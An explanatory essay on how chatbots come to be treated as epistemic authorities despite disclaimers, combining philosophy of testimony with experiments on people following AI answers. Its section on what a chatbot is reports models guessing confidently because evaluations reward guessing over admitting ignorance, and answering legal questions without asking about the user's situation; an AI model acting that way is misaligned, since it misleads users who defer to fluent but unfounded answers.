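# How Chatbots Gain Epistemic Authority They Do Not Claim

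## Background: believing something because a source says so

An epistemic (knowledge-related) authority is a source that a person relies on to settle what to believe about a subject, because the source is better placed to know the truth. Doctors and encyclopedias have long filled this role. Chatbots now fill it too, though their answers often appear directly above a notice that the chatbot can be wrong.

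In an invented example, Maya has moved out of a rented flat, and her landlord has not returned the deposit. She asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep it. The chatbot answers with a clear yes and explains that leases like hers usually allow deductions for cleaning and repairs, and that the landlord has sent her a list of both. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes appears below the answer. Maya also has an email in which the landlord promised to return the money, but she did not show it to the chatbot. After reading the answer, she stops thinking about the email.

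Many people could do the same. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people that the British law reform charity helped to run from December 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Housing was one of the common subjects, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). The respondents came from an online survey panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the general public, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Using a chatbot also doesn't mean letting its answer settle the matter, so 233 is an upper bound on how many of the 1,428 did what Maya did.

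### Testimony and deference

Maya may not have made a mistake, because people learn most of what they know by believing what others say. *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Lipton, 1998) gives everyday examples, such as that the earth is round, that you think with your brain, when your birthday is, and who your biological parents are. Hardly anyone has checked the first two, and nobody can settle the last two without help. C. S. Lewis guessed that ninety-nine per cent of beliefs rest on authority, and few philosophers would put the share low. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most philosophers agree that the word of others is perhaps the only route to knowledge as broad as people usually think they have. They disagree about how and when testimony provides knowledge.

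Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone that something is so, in court or anywhere else, and also for the belief or knowledge gained by being told. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every case in which one person tells another something, so a neighbour who mentions that the bus leaves at nine is testifying. A chatbot's answer looks like testimony, but philosophers dispute whether a machine can tell anybody anything, and so whether the answer is testimony.

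Deference is adopting a source's answer because the source gave it. Suppose Maya had read the chatbot's reasons, checked the clause on deductions in her lease and concluded for herself that the landlord was right. She would have ended up with the same belief, and the chatbot would have helped by showing her where to look, but she would not have deferred to it.

A rough test for the difference comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* started much of the current debate. One of her conditions on authority, which Baril's review of the book sets out as content-independence, is that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. For Maya, the test is whether she would have accepted an equally fluent "no". If so, she was deferring, whatever reasons came with the "yes". The test is harder to apply to chatbots than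 it sounds, because they nearly always supply reasons, and a reader who skims these and takes the conclusion may sincerely think that the reasons persuaded her.

### Authority, domain and expertise

People defer to some sources more than others, with good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two people who each identify a plant as poison oak. One is a local who knows a little about plants, and the other has a doctorate in plant biology and studies that species. Both can pass on knowledge, but a belief based on the botanist's word is better supported. The botanist is an epistemic authority on the matter, and the local is not, or is much less of one.

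A source has such authority only within its domain, the range of questions on which it is better placed than the person asking. In the survey article *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) gives the example of a virologist and a philosopher of knowledge, who should listen to each other on different questions. Authority can lapse, as when a doctor whose advice has been sound for years prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The source must also be substantially better placed than the asker. If one person is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second, but allows in *False Authorities* (2024) that a small gap may count when much is at stake.

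The source does not have to be a person. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities of a kind, and Jäger uses the word "source" in a later definition to leave room for AI systems.

A source can be an epistemic authority without being an expert, although the Stanford article treats expertise as part of authority. An expert is someone above a general threshold. On Alvin Goldman's definition, which Jäger quotes, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones. Authority is a relation between a source and a particular person. A grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe is an authority for him, although she is not an ichthyologist, and most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children but for few other people. An expert may also fail to be an authority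 for someone if he cannot put an answer in terms she can use. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the same distinction to machines.

For Maya, this means the relevant question is whether the chatbot was better placed than she was, rather than whether it has a lawyer's expertise. Her question ("may the landlord keep my deposit?") depends on both the general rules about deposits and what her landlord had promised her. The chatbot was very likely better placed on the rules, since she had never read them, but it was plainly worse placed on the promise, since she had the email and it did not.

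*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes expertise, which covers a field, from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the person's view of that question is. An excellent tenancy lawyer who had not seen the email would have lacked the same information as the chatbot, though she would probably have asked whether the landlord had put anything in writing.

### De facto and legitimate authority

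Epistemic authority, as defined here, requires that a person let the source settle the question and that the source be better placed to answer it. One condition can hold without the other. Political philosophers make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state is a de facto authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule. A state can meet this definition without having that right. A state's authority mainly gives people reasons to act, while a doctor's diagnosis gives them a reason to believe, but the distinction applies to both.

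In matters of belief, a de facto authority is a source that people treat as an authority, whether or not they should. A legitimate authority is one that people are justified in treating that way. Some writers use these terms differently. Jäger calls a source a de facto authority when it is better placed to know, whatever anyone thinks of it, and theorists in the tradition of Max Weber often call an authority legitimate when people merely accept it as legitimate.

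As Jäger allows, a person can be justified in taking someone for an authority who is not in fact better placed to know. A patient may have every reason to trust a doctor with a framed diploma and a full waiting room, even if the diploma is forged. A person can also pick a reliable source from a search page by luck, without being justified in trusting it. A full description of Maya's position therefore has to record whether she let the chatbot's answer settle the matter, how well placed the chatbot was to give it, and what grounds she had for thinking it well placed. If she did let the answer settle the matter, the chatbot was a de facto authority for her, and whether it was a legitimate one depends on her grounds.

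### What a chatbot is

A chatbot of the kind Maya used writes replies using a large language model, a statistical model first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text carries no labels for true and false. The model learns what fluent writing looks like, so its spelling is nearly always right, but no pattern in the text lets it work out an arbitrary and rarely mentioned fact such as a stranger's birthday. Later training turns the model into an assistant and removes many errors, but not all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to the way developers train and test models. If a test gives no points for admitting ignorance, a model does better to guess a birthday, since it has one chance in 365 of being right. On one test of short factual questions,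 an older OpenAI model gave right answers 24% of the time and a newer one 22%, but the older model was wrong 75% of the time, against 26% for the newer one, which declined to answer about half the questions. Models have improved since, and many now look things up before they reply. Even so, they still give wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to invented material in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

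The answer to Maya might state the usual rule correctly and still be wrong about her deposit, because the email was missing. The Tenants' Union of NSW, an Australian tenants' organisation, warns that tenancy disputes often depend on past dealings and verbal agreements, which a chatbot often cannot see. A chatbot could ask about them, but in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), legal experts complain that current models tend to answer without first understanding the user's situation and aims. One personal injury law expert noted that chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries.

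Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this fault. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of questions about leases, measured the share of right answers and, more strictly, the share of trustworthy responses. The stricter measure covers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the system should have answered at all, rather than asking for clarification, declining or referring the user elsewhere. Between the study's lower and higher results, right answers rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, while trustworthy responses rose from 58.7% to 82.3%. At the lower end, nearly a quarter of all responses gave the right answer but failed the stricter measure.

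### The questions in Maya's case

A verdict on Maya has to settle several questions, and the order matters, since the later ones often presuppose an answer to the earlier.

1. Can the chatbot have authority over what she believes when neither it nor its maker claims any? If authority exists only where someone claims it, the line below the answer ends the inquiry at once.

2. Did she treat it as an authority? She stopped thinking about the email, which suggests so, but she may simply have been tired of the dispute. An observer needs some way of telling.

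3. What led her to treat it that way? The clear wording and the reasons are candidates, and neither is proof of accuracy.

4. Is the answer testimony? The rules for trusting speakers grew up around people, who can lie, vouch for what they say and take the blame. They may not fit a program.

5. Did she have good grounds to trust this answer, on this question? Good experience with recipes or spelling would not obviously count.

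6. Suppose that she did. Should the answer have replaced her own reasons, the email among them, as Zagzebski holds that an authority's view does, or should Maya have weighed the two together?

7. Does the disclaimer, the general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, alter any of these verdicts? It was there before she asked, and it would have been the same under a correct answer.

8. What do such notices do to real users? Experiments can test whether people who see a general notice rely on the AI any less, and whether a warning attached to a particular doubtful claim works better.

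## Whether authority has to be claimed

It is nearly true of governments that authority exists only where someone claims it. Zagzebski modelled her account of epistemic authority on an account of government, so it matters how far the same is true when the authority is over belief rather than action.

### Authority over action

Her model was the "service conception" of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz (2006) asks in *The Problem of Authority* how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. He answers that an authority can do people a service. People have reasons for action before anyone gives them orders, such as a driver's reason not to hit other cars, but they often act on those reasons badly when each works alone. An authority issues directives that should reflect these reasons, and people follow the directives instead of working from the reasons directly.

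Raz calls a directive like this a preemptive reason. We weigh most reasons against one another, but a preemptive reason is both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on certain other considerations. The person may still think about those considerations, provided that she doesn't act on them. A preemptive reason can exclude only a narrow range of considerations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction excludes an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but might not exclude the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

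Under Raz's test of legitimacy, the "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. The test does not mention claiming authority. But McMyler (2014) points out in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that it applies only once somebody has tried to exercise authority. Someone who would write excellent traffic rules, but has never issued any, has no authority over drivers.

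Claims matter more directly to de facto authority. In his 1985 essay *Authority, Law, and Morality*, Raz wrote that a legal system in force claims legitimate authority, or people believe it has it, or both. He also thought that every legal system does make the claim, because its officials impose duties and speak of the obedience people owe.

Giving an order already involves claiming the right to give it, so a ruler who claimed no such right would be odd. If a mayor announces a curfew but adds that she has no right to impose one and that nobody has a duty to keep it, her disclaimer cancels the order. She may still be warning people that the streets are dangerous or threatening them with the police, and they may stay at home for either reason.

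Even so, Raz's "or" allows for de facto authority that nobody claims. A retired village chief may insist that he is only an old man with opinions, but if the villagers do whatever he suggests, he has de facto authority over them whether he wants it or not.

### Authority over belief

Raz thought that his conception of authority covered experts as well as officials. In a passage McMyler quotes, Raz writes that benefiting from expert advice requires "allowing it to pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". Zagzebski developed this idea at length in her 2012 book, where she argues against the epistemic egoist, who relies on her own faculties for all her reasons to believe things. Zagzebski argues that an egoist who reflects carefully will find herself committed to believing some things on authority.

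The argument starts from the fact that nobody can check their own faculties from outside. A person can test her memory against a photograph, but only by trusting her eyes, and she can't test her eyes without trusting something else. She trusts her faculties anyway, which for Zagzebski means that she believes they will get her to the truth, feels confident in them and acts accordingly. Zagzebski thinks it is rational to keep trusting them even after noticing that they can't be checked from outside. On her account, being rational means doing better what the mind does naturally, which includes removing conflicts among its own states. Someone who kept relying on her memory while believing it worthless would have a lasting conflict of this kind.

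Other normal adults also want the truth and have much the same powers as the egoist. If she trusts her own powers and treats like cases alike, she should trust theirs to some extent. Someone else's belief therefore always gives her some reason to believe the same thing, though other reasons may easily outweigh it. The reason is stronger if the other person is conscientious, by which Zagzebski means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. But the egoist will also judge that certain people are better than she is at getting the truth in some domain, because they have more of the qualities she trusts in herself. Zagzebski concludes that the egoist should let such a person stand in for her in that domain and adopt that person's belief.

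Two critics question the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Baril imagines that you trust yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do. This gives you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours, unless you would also get a cupcake for trusting him. Freedom from inner conflict looks like a reward of the same kind. Anderson (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief*, finds the weak principle plausible but doubts that it applies widely. People are about equally good at telling the time or seeing that it is raining, but they differ in aptitude and training on harder questions. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, answers that the attitude matters even when it doesn't change the verdict, since presuming other people innocent is different from making them prove it.

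This step does little for chatbots, whatever the argument achieves for people. It relies on likeness, and a program that learned to predict text is not like its user in the way that another adult is, so trusting herself doesn't commit the user to trusting a chatbot. The final step doesn't require likeness. A person can judge that something does better than she does without thinking that it resembles her, as people do with pocket calculators. So under Zagzebski's theory a chatbot could be an authority for Maya, but she has no default reason to trust it.

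### What makes a source an authority

Zagzebski adapts several of Raz's theses to describe the authority that results. According to her preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason replaces my other relevant reasons instead of adding to them. Her example is a driver at a red light. The driver could give many reasons for stopping, such as the risk of a crash, but if she stops because the law requires it, the law is her reason. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) adds that the replaced reasons still count on any question outside the authority's scope. Whether replacement is the right response to an authority is a separate dispute.

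Content-independence, the condition behind the question of whether Maya would have accepted an equally fluent "no", also comes from Raz. So does the thesis about what justifies authority, which Zagzebski gives in two versions. In the first, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by trying to work the matter out myself. In the second, I judge that the belief I take from them is more likely to withstand my own conscientious reflection than one I try to work out myself. She offers the second version because our only test of whether a belief is true, in the end, is whether it holds up as we go on thinking and learning.

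Anderson objects that this asks people to predict evidence they have not yet seen. They may not even know whether they are being conscientious, just as a student may find out whether he did his best only when he gets his marks. Both difficulties apply to someone in Maya's position, who would have to judge how an answer about tenancy law will look to her once she has learned more about the subject.

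Whether authority has to be claimed depends on who does the judging, and in both versions that is the person who adopts the belief. The source's opinion of its own standing is only one more thing she might consider.

Treating something as an authority does not make it a legitimate one. Zagzebski gives the example of someone who considers a question settled because a loved one believes a particular answer, though being loved doesn't give anyone the power to settle questions. Similarly, a user who accepts a chatbot's answers out of fondness or habit makes it a de facto authority for herself, but not a legitimate one.

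### Belief and telling

Zagzebski drops Raz's requirement that an authority issue directives. As Anderson explains, on her account an authority need not have the right to command me, tell me anything, or even know that I exist. In her example, someone wants to attend a lecture but does not know which room it is in. He follows a group of people who he knows are going there and takes their belief about its location as authoritative, though none of them has spoken to him. Zagzebski calls this the authority of belief and extends it to thermometers and GPS devices.

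The authority of testimony arises when one person tells another something. The listener has to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as her accuracy. The speaker asks for that trust, and in return takes on some responsibility for whether the listener is right to believe her. Suppose a man looking for a lecture follows a woman he thinks is going to it. He could fairly complain to her if she had told him the lecture was upstairs and it wasn't, but not if he had followed her silently and she was heading for the cloakroom.

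McMyler denies that the silent group has any authority. Zagzebski agrees with Raz that authority is a normative power, an ability to change what other people have reason to do or believe. For Raz, a person exercises such a power by performing a type of act that people would generally perform only if they wanted to bring about the change. This explains how someone can sign a binding contract without realising it, since people generally sign such documents to bind themselves. Giving an order is also an act of this type, but walking to a lecture isn't, and neither is believing that the lecture is upstairs, since nobody holds a belief in order to give other people reasons. McMyler compares the case to a gardener copying her neighbour's techniques. She may be wise to copy them, but she isn't obeying the neighbour, who hasn't told her to do anything.

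Two further objections apply to testimony as well. One is that preemptive reasons may make no sense for belief. Raz's preemptive reasons are reasons for not acting on other reasons, and McMyler finds nothing parallel in belief. A reason to believe something, such as that the lecture is upstairs, bears on whether it is true. Believing something for a certain reason is not a statement that could be true or false, so no evidence can bear on its truth.

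The other objection is that preemption, even if it makes sense, isn't enough for authority. A driver might follow her GPS without giving any weight to her own sense of direction, and still not be obeying it. McMyler thinks preemption leaves out what philosophers have found troubling about authority, that one agent freely submits to another. He suggests explaining this submission in terms of responsibility. When a person believes a speaker, she hands over part of the responsibility for her belief and the speaker accepts it. She can't hand any to a GPS, because only agents can bear responsibility.

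Zagzebski concedes that the authority of belief is weaker than the authority of testimony, and that the power to give preemptive reasons is not enough for authority "in its most interesting sense". But she keeps the authority of belief, because someone who knows better than I do how to act on my reasons knew it before telling me anything. That person therefore passed Raz's test before speaking, and a GPS can pass it without speaking to anyone in the relevant sense.

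This reply seems right about justification. The lecture-goer has the same grounds for following the group whether or not McMyler would call it an authority, and both philosophers would presumably advise him to follow. Their remaining disagreement is partly about the choice of word, and Zagzebski calls it minimal. But anyone who calls the silent group an authority has to remember that nobody in it has promised the follower anything.

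### How orders differ from statements

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts that an authority gives preemptive reasons for belief, but thinks that Zagzebski followed Raz too closely. A practical authority can create a reason where none existed, as when a directive gives everyone a duty to drive on the left. An epistemic authority can pass on the good reasons she has for a belief, but can't create new ones by speaking. If a geologist has no good reason to think that a slope is stable, her saying so gives her listeners only a misleading reason to think it.

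Keren explains this using what Raz called the no-difference thesis, which says that an authority does not change what people ought to do and at most gives them new reasons to believe they ought to do it. Raz rejected the thesis for governments. Keren holds that its counterpart for belief is true, but Zagzebski holds that it is false because being told something by an authority gives the listener a reason they did not have before. They appear to mean different things, since she is describing what the listener gains and he is asking where good reasons come from. Zagzebski grants that he has found an interesting difference, but thinks it concerns the conditions for using authority responsibly.

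The difference also explains why an order loses its force when the speaker disclaims authority, while a statement may remain nearly as credible. The mayor's curfew would have created a duty to obey, but if she disclaims the right to impose it, no one has that duty. If the botanist who studies poison oak says, "I'm no authority, but that's poison oak," it would still be foolish to touch the plant, because she has the same training and evidence as before. Her disclaimer would matter if it were a sign that she was guessing.

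Keren also objects to the claim that a source is justified as an authority for me if I would do better by following it. In his example, Al knows that he will probably get a certain question wrong by himself, and would be slightly less likely to get it wrong if he followed Sue, a second-year student. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Al would be right 20% of the time alone and 25% of the time with Sue. Following her is the best he can do, but if someone asked him how he knew the answer, it would not be enough to say that his other methods were worse. Zagzebski had noticed the problem and conceded that her test needs qualifying. Keren would also require Al to be justified in thinking that Sue has good reasons for her view.

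Thermometers have no reasons, so the remedy must be adjusted to apply to instruments. The natural version requires the user to have good grounds for thinking that the reading depends in the right way on the temperature. For Maya, the corresponding question is whether the chatbot's answer depended on the facts that decided her case, and it could not have depended on one of those facts, the landlord's promise.

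Keren also points out that a person who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgment, an option that many decisions do not allow. Raz had argued for preemption with the case of an investor whose adviser judges better than she does whether to sell some shares. If she sometimes follows her own view instead, she will do worse than the adviser. But an investor who fails to decide has in effect decided not to sell. Keren suggests that when the question is what to believe, a person who disagrees with an expert should sometimes suspend judgment.

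Suppose an expert gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, I get 60% right, and our mistakes are independent. If I always follow the expert, I form true beliefs on 80% of the questions and false ones on 20%. If I suspend judgment whenever we disagree, my false beliefs fall to 8% and my true ones to 48%. With these numbers, suspending judgment is better only if I think a false belief is more than about two and two-thirds times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski makes the same general point in reply, saying that how often a person should suspend judgment depends on how much she hates error compared with how much she loves truth. She adds that the authority also has three options, one of which is to say that the matter is undecided. If it often says so, its followers have less reason to suspend judgment themselves.

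*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) goes further than Keren, arguing that political and epistemic authority differ so much that Raz's arguments cannot be extended to belief. If that is correct, Zagzebski loses an argument for preemption, but the botanist and the silent crowd on its way to the lecture would still be worth relying on.

### Answering while disowning authority

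On Zagzebski's account of the authority of belief, a source does not have to claim authority to have it. If a source answers a question but denies being an authority, the denial does not directly change its authority. The denial can matter only if it gives the user reason to think that the source is less likely to be right.

On McMyler's account, the denial matters a great deal, because a person who says "the lecture is upstairs, but don't take my word for it" has refused the responsibility that would have made her an authority for the listener. A chatbot also lacks this authority unless it is an agent that can bear responsibility and tell people things, which philosophers dispute. McMyler mentions in passing that an instrument might derive authority from its designers. A chatbot's authority could then come from its maker, which certainly can bear responsibility. But a maker that puts a disclaimer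 under every answer is presumably trying not to lend the chatbot that authority.

Keren compares two speakers, Trevor and Esther. Trevor says "trust me", so he can't criticise his listeners for believing him without looking at their other evidence, because he invited them to do that. Esther offers good evidence for the same conclusion. She can later tell her listeners that they were right but should have considered everything else before making up their minds. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes puts its maker in Esther's position, because the maker can say that Maya ought to have checked if her belief turns out to be false. But the chatbot's answer was a clear yes with reasons attached, which is how Trevor would have written it.

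Zagzebski's authority of belief, as she extends it to instruments, is therefore the sense of "authority" that fits the chatbot. The name is awkward because we needn't suppose that a chatbot has beliefs. A person can use its answer as they would use a thermometer reading. In this sense, the chatbot can have de facto authority over Maya without claiming any, much as the retired chief does over his village. Legitimate authority doesn't require a claim either, so the maker can't remove either kind just by disclaiming it.

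The comparison with a thermometer is limited because a thermometer doesn't talk. The chatbot answered Maya in sentences addressed to her, about her lease, and a person who wrote them would ordinarily take on some responsibility for what she came to believe. Maya may have felt that she was handing over part of that responsibility, as she would to a solicitor. But if the chatbot is an authority only in the way an instrument is, nobody accepted that responsibility, and she is still fully responsible for what she believes about her deposit.

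## How to tell whether people treat a chatbot as an authority

If a chatbot can have de facto authority without claiming any, the evidence for it has to come from its users. That evidence is often ambiguous. Maya, for example, may have stopped thinking about the landlord's email just because she was tired. Researchers have tried to get clearer evidence by measuring whether people give an AI's answers as their own, how far they shift their own views towards those answers, whether they still say "I don't know", how sure they are afterwards, and whether they check.

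### Following right and wrong answers

A follow rate is the share of cases in which people who saw the chatbot's answer gave it as their own. A high follow rate is weak evidence of authority, because people who know a subject will often agree with a good chatbot without relying on it. Comparing the follow rate on right answers with the follow rate on wrong ones is more informative.

Suppose Maya lets the chatbot's answers replace all her own reasons. She can then no longer use those reasons to notice when an answer is wrong, so she will accept wrong answers as often as right ones. If she still gives her own reasons some weight, and they are any good, she will accept right answers more often. A higher follow rate on right answers than on wrong ones is therefore a sign that people still give their own reasons some weight.

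However, equal rates do not prove that people are replacing their own reasons with the chatbot's answer. If you ask people for the population of a town they have never heard of, they will follow right and wrong answers equally often because they have no reasons of their own to replace.

The comparison also needs an experimenter to decide at random when the AI will be wrong. In ordinary use, chatbots make more mistakes on hard questions, where users also know less, and this would distort the gap. Randomising also lets the experimenter test, across a whole group, whether people would have accepted an equally fluent "no", which it is too late to test with Maya.

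Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments of this kind in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

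In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot beside each question, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

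Those figures include the many cases in which people did not open the chat. People consulted the chatbot on 54.4% of the questions where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

### What the gap shows

People followed the chatbot's right answers more often than its wrong ones, and the gap of 12.9 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance. They chose whether to consult the chatbot before they could see its answer, so that choice can't explain the gap. Some of them must have used their own reasoning, if only to spot a flaw in the chatbot's explanation. Total replacement can have happened in at most 79.8% of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, since they rejected its answer in the rest.

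The true share is probably lower, because some of the people who appeared to follow the chatbot into error would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving that answer.

A better measure of the chatbot's influence is how many fewer right answers people gave after consulting it. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it rejected its answer 20.2% of the time, so they were right at most that often. If they would otherwise have been right as often as people working alone, consulting the chatbot more than halved the number of right answers they gave.

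That comparison is unfair if people mainly consulted the chatbot when they were stuck. We can check this roughly using Shaw and Nave's figures. When the chatbot was set to be right, people who consulted and followed it account for about 50 of the 71 percentage points of accuracy (54.4% × 92.7%). The other 21 or so points come from the 45.6% of cases in which people didn't consult it, so they were right in about 45% of those, almost exactly the score of people working alone. This suggests that the cases in which people did consult the chatbot were probably about average in difficulty for them.

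The people who consulted the chatbot most trusted AI more and scored lower on a scale of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The follow rates describe these people better than they describe everyone else. In about 42% of all cases where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people consulted it and gave that answer as their own.

So the chatbot strongly influenced those who consulted it, but some of them still used their own judgment. The follow rate doesn't show how the influence worked. A person may have solved the puzzle and then dropped her solution because the chatbot disagreed, which is replacement in the full sense. She may never have tried to solve it, so she had no solution to replace. Or she may have read the explanation and found it convincing, which is not deference.

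Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their pooled experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case of following the wrong answer as surrender. But that would include someone who thought about a question for two minutes, fell for the tempting answer, and then found that the chatbot agreed.

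### Time pressure, money and feedback

The other two experiments changed the conditions. In Study 2, 485 people took the test, and about half of them had 30 seconds for each question. In Study 3, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The follow rates, among people who consulted the chatbot, were:

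| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

With a 30-second limit, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers at least as often as its right ones, as total replacement predicts. But the limit also left them with fewer reasons of their own. On a question they had to answer without the chatbot, people with the limit were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people without it. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how selective people were, so the reversed gap between following right and wrong answers may be noise.

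The time limit reduced accuracy less among people who used a chatbot that was right. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it once or never scored 34.0%.

Payment and feedback had the clearest effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers instead of 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Evidently, many could have caught the chatbot's mistakes all along but hadn't been trying. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which also let people discover within a few questions that the chatbot was often wrong. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

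This suggests that people in these experiments gave the chatbot much of its authority by default and could withdraw it when they had a reason to. Maya has more than 20 cents at stake, but she won't find out within seconds whether the answer was right. She may find out months later, or never if she gives up her claim.

### How far people move

Following is all or nothing, but many questions have answers that allow for degrees. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice:

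weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose Maya first guesses that the landlord may keep £200 of her deposit. The chatbot's estimate is £600, and she settles on £500. She has moved £300 of the £400 between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

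If an authority's answer replaces a person's own reasons, the weight should be 1. If she adds the answer to her other reasons, the weight will usually be between 0 and 1. People tend to move only about a third of the way toward a human adviser's answer, according to a 2006 review of research on advice, cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Most advisers in those experiments therefore did not have the kind of authority that replaces people's own reasons, and people would often have been more accurate if they had moved halfway.

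A weight of 1 doesn't prove that someone replaced her own judgment with the advice, because if her first answer was a blind guess, she may weigh everything she knows and still end up at the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a group's mean weight can be 0.5 whether everyone splits the difference or half adopt the advice and half ignore it. When the advice is very close to the first answer, a trivial change produces a very large weight.

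A more serious drawback of using this measure for chatbots is that people must first give their own answer. Asking Maya for her own figure first would make her think about the deposit, and perhaps about the email, when she might ordinarily go straight to the chatbot. The measure may therefore understate how much authority a chatbot has over people who would otherwise not form their own view.

### Saying "I don't know"

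Treating a source as an authority can also affect whether a person answers a question at all. For example, a chatbot offers an answer to someone who might otherwise have suspended judgment about whether her landlord may keep her deposit.

Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model that the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

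In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded AI answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%. In the remaining experiments, some people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

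| Experiment | Payment rule | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results, and people declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. Access to AI did not weaken the effect of payment on declining, although the researchers had predicted it would. Payment slightly raised the share who declined in some comparisons, with or without AI, but even when paid, people with AI always declined far less often than people without it.

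Without payment, whether people decline to answer is an imperfect sign of what they believe. A wrong guess had no penalty, so a person could type in the AI's answer without being convinced of it, and even a tentative "green?" counted as an answer. Under the payment rule, a person who wants the money should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. Most people with AI still answered, which suggests that they thought the AI's answers were probably right, though some may not have cared about ten cents.

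The fall in the share of right answers, from 27.5% to 9.2% in the groups without payment, is more revealing. If people had used the AI only where they knew nothing, they would have given more answers and about as many right ones. They must therefore have given up right answers that they knew or could have worked out.

Marcoccia and colleagues do not report follow rates, but their materials allow an estimate. The study used eighteen pre-recorded AI answers, three for each question. One of them would count as correct under the scoring key (that the turtle is green), and arguably so would another (that a football team plays in white with blue trim). Someone who copied every AI answer would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%. People with AI and no payment scored 7% to 11%, about what near-total copying would produce.

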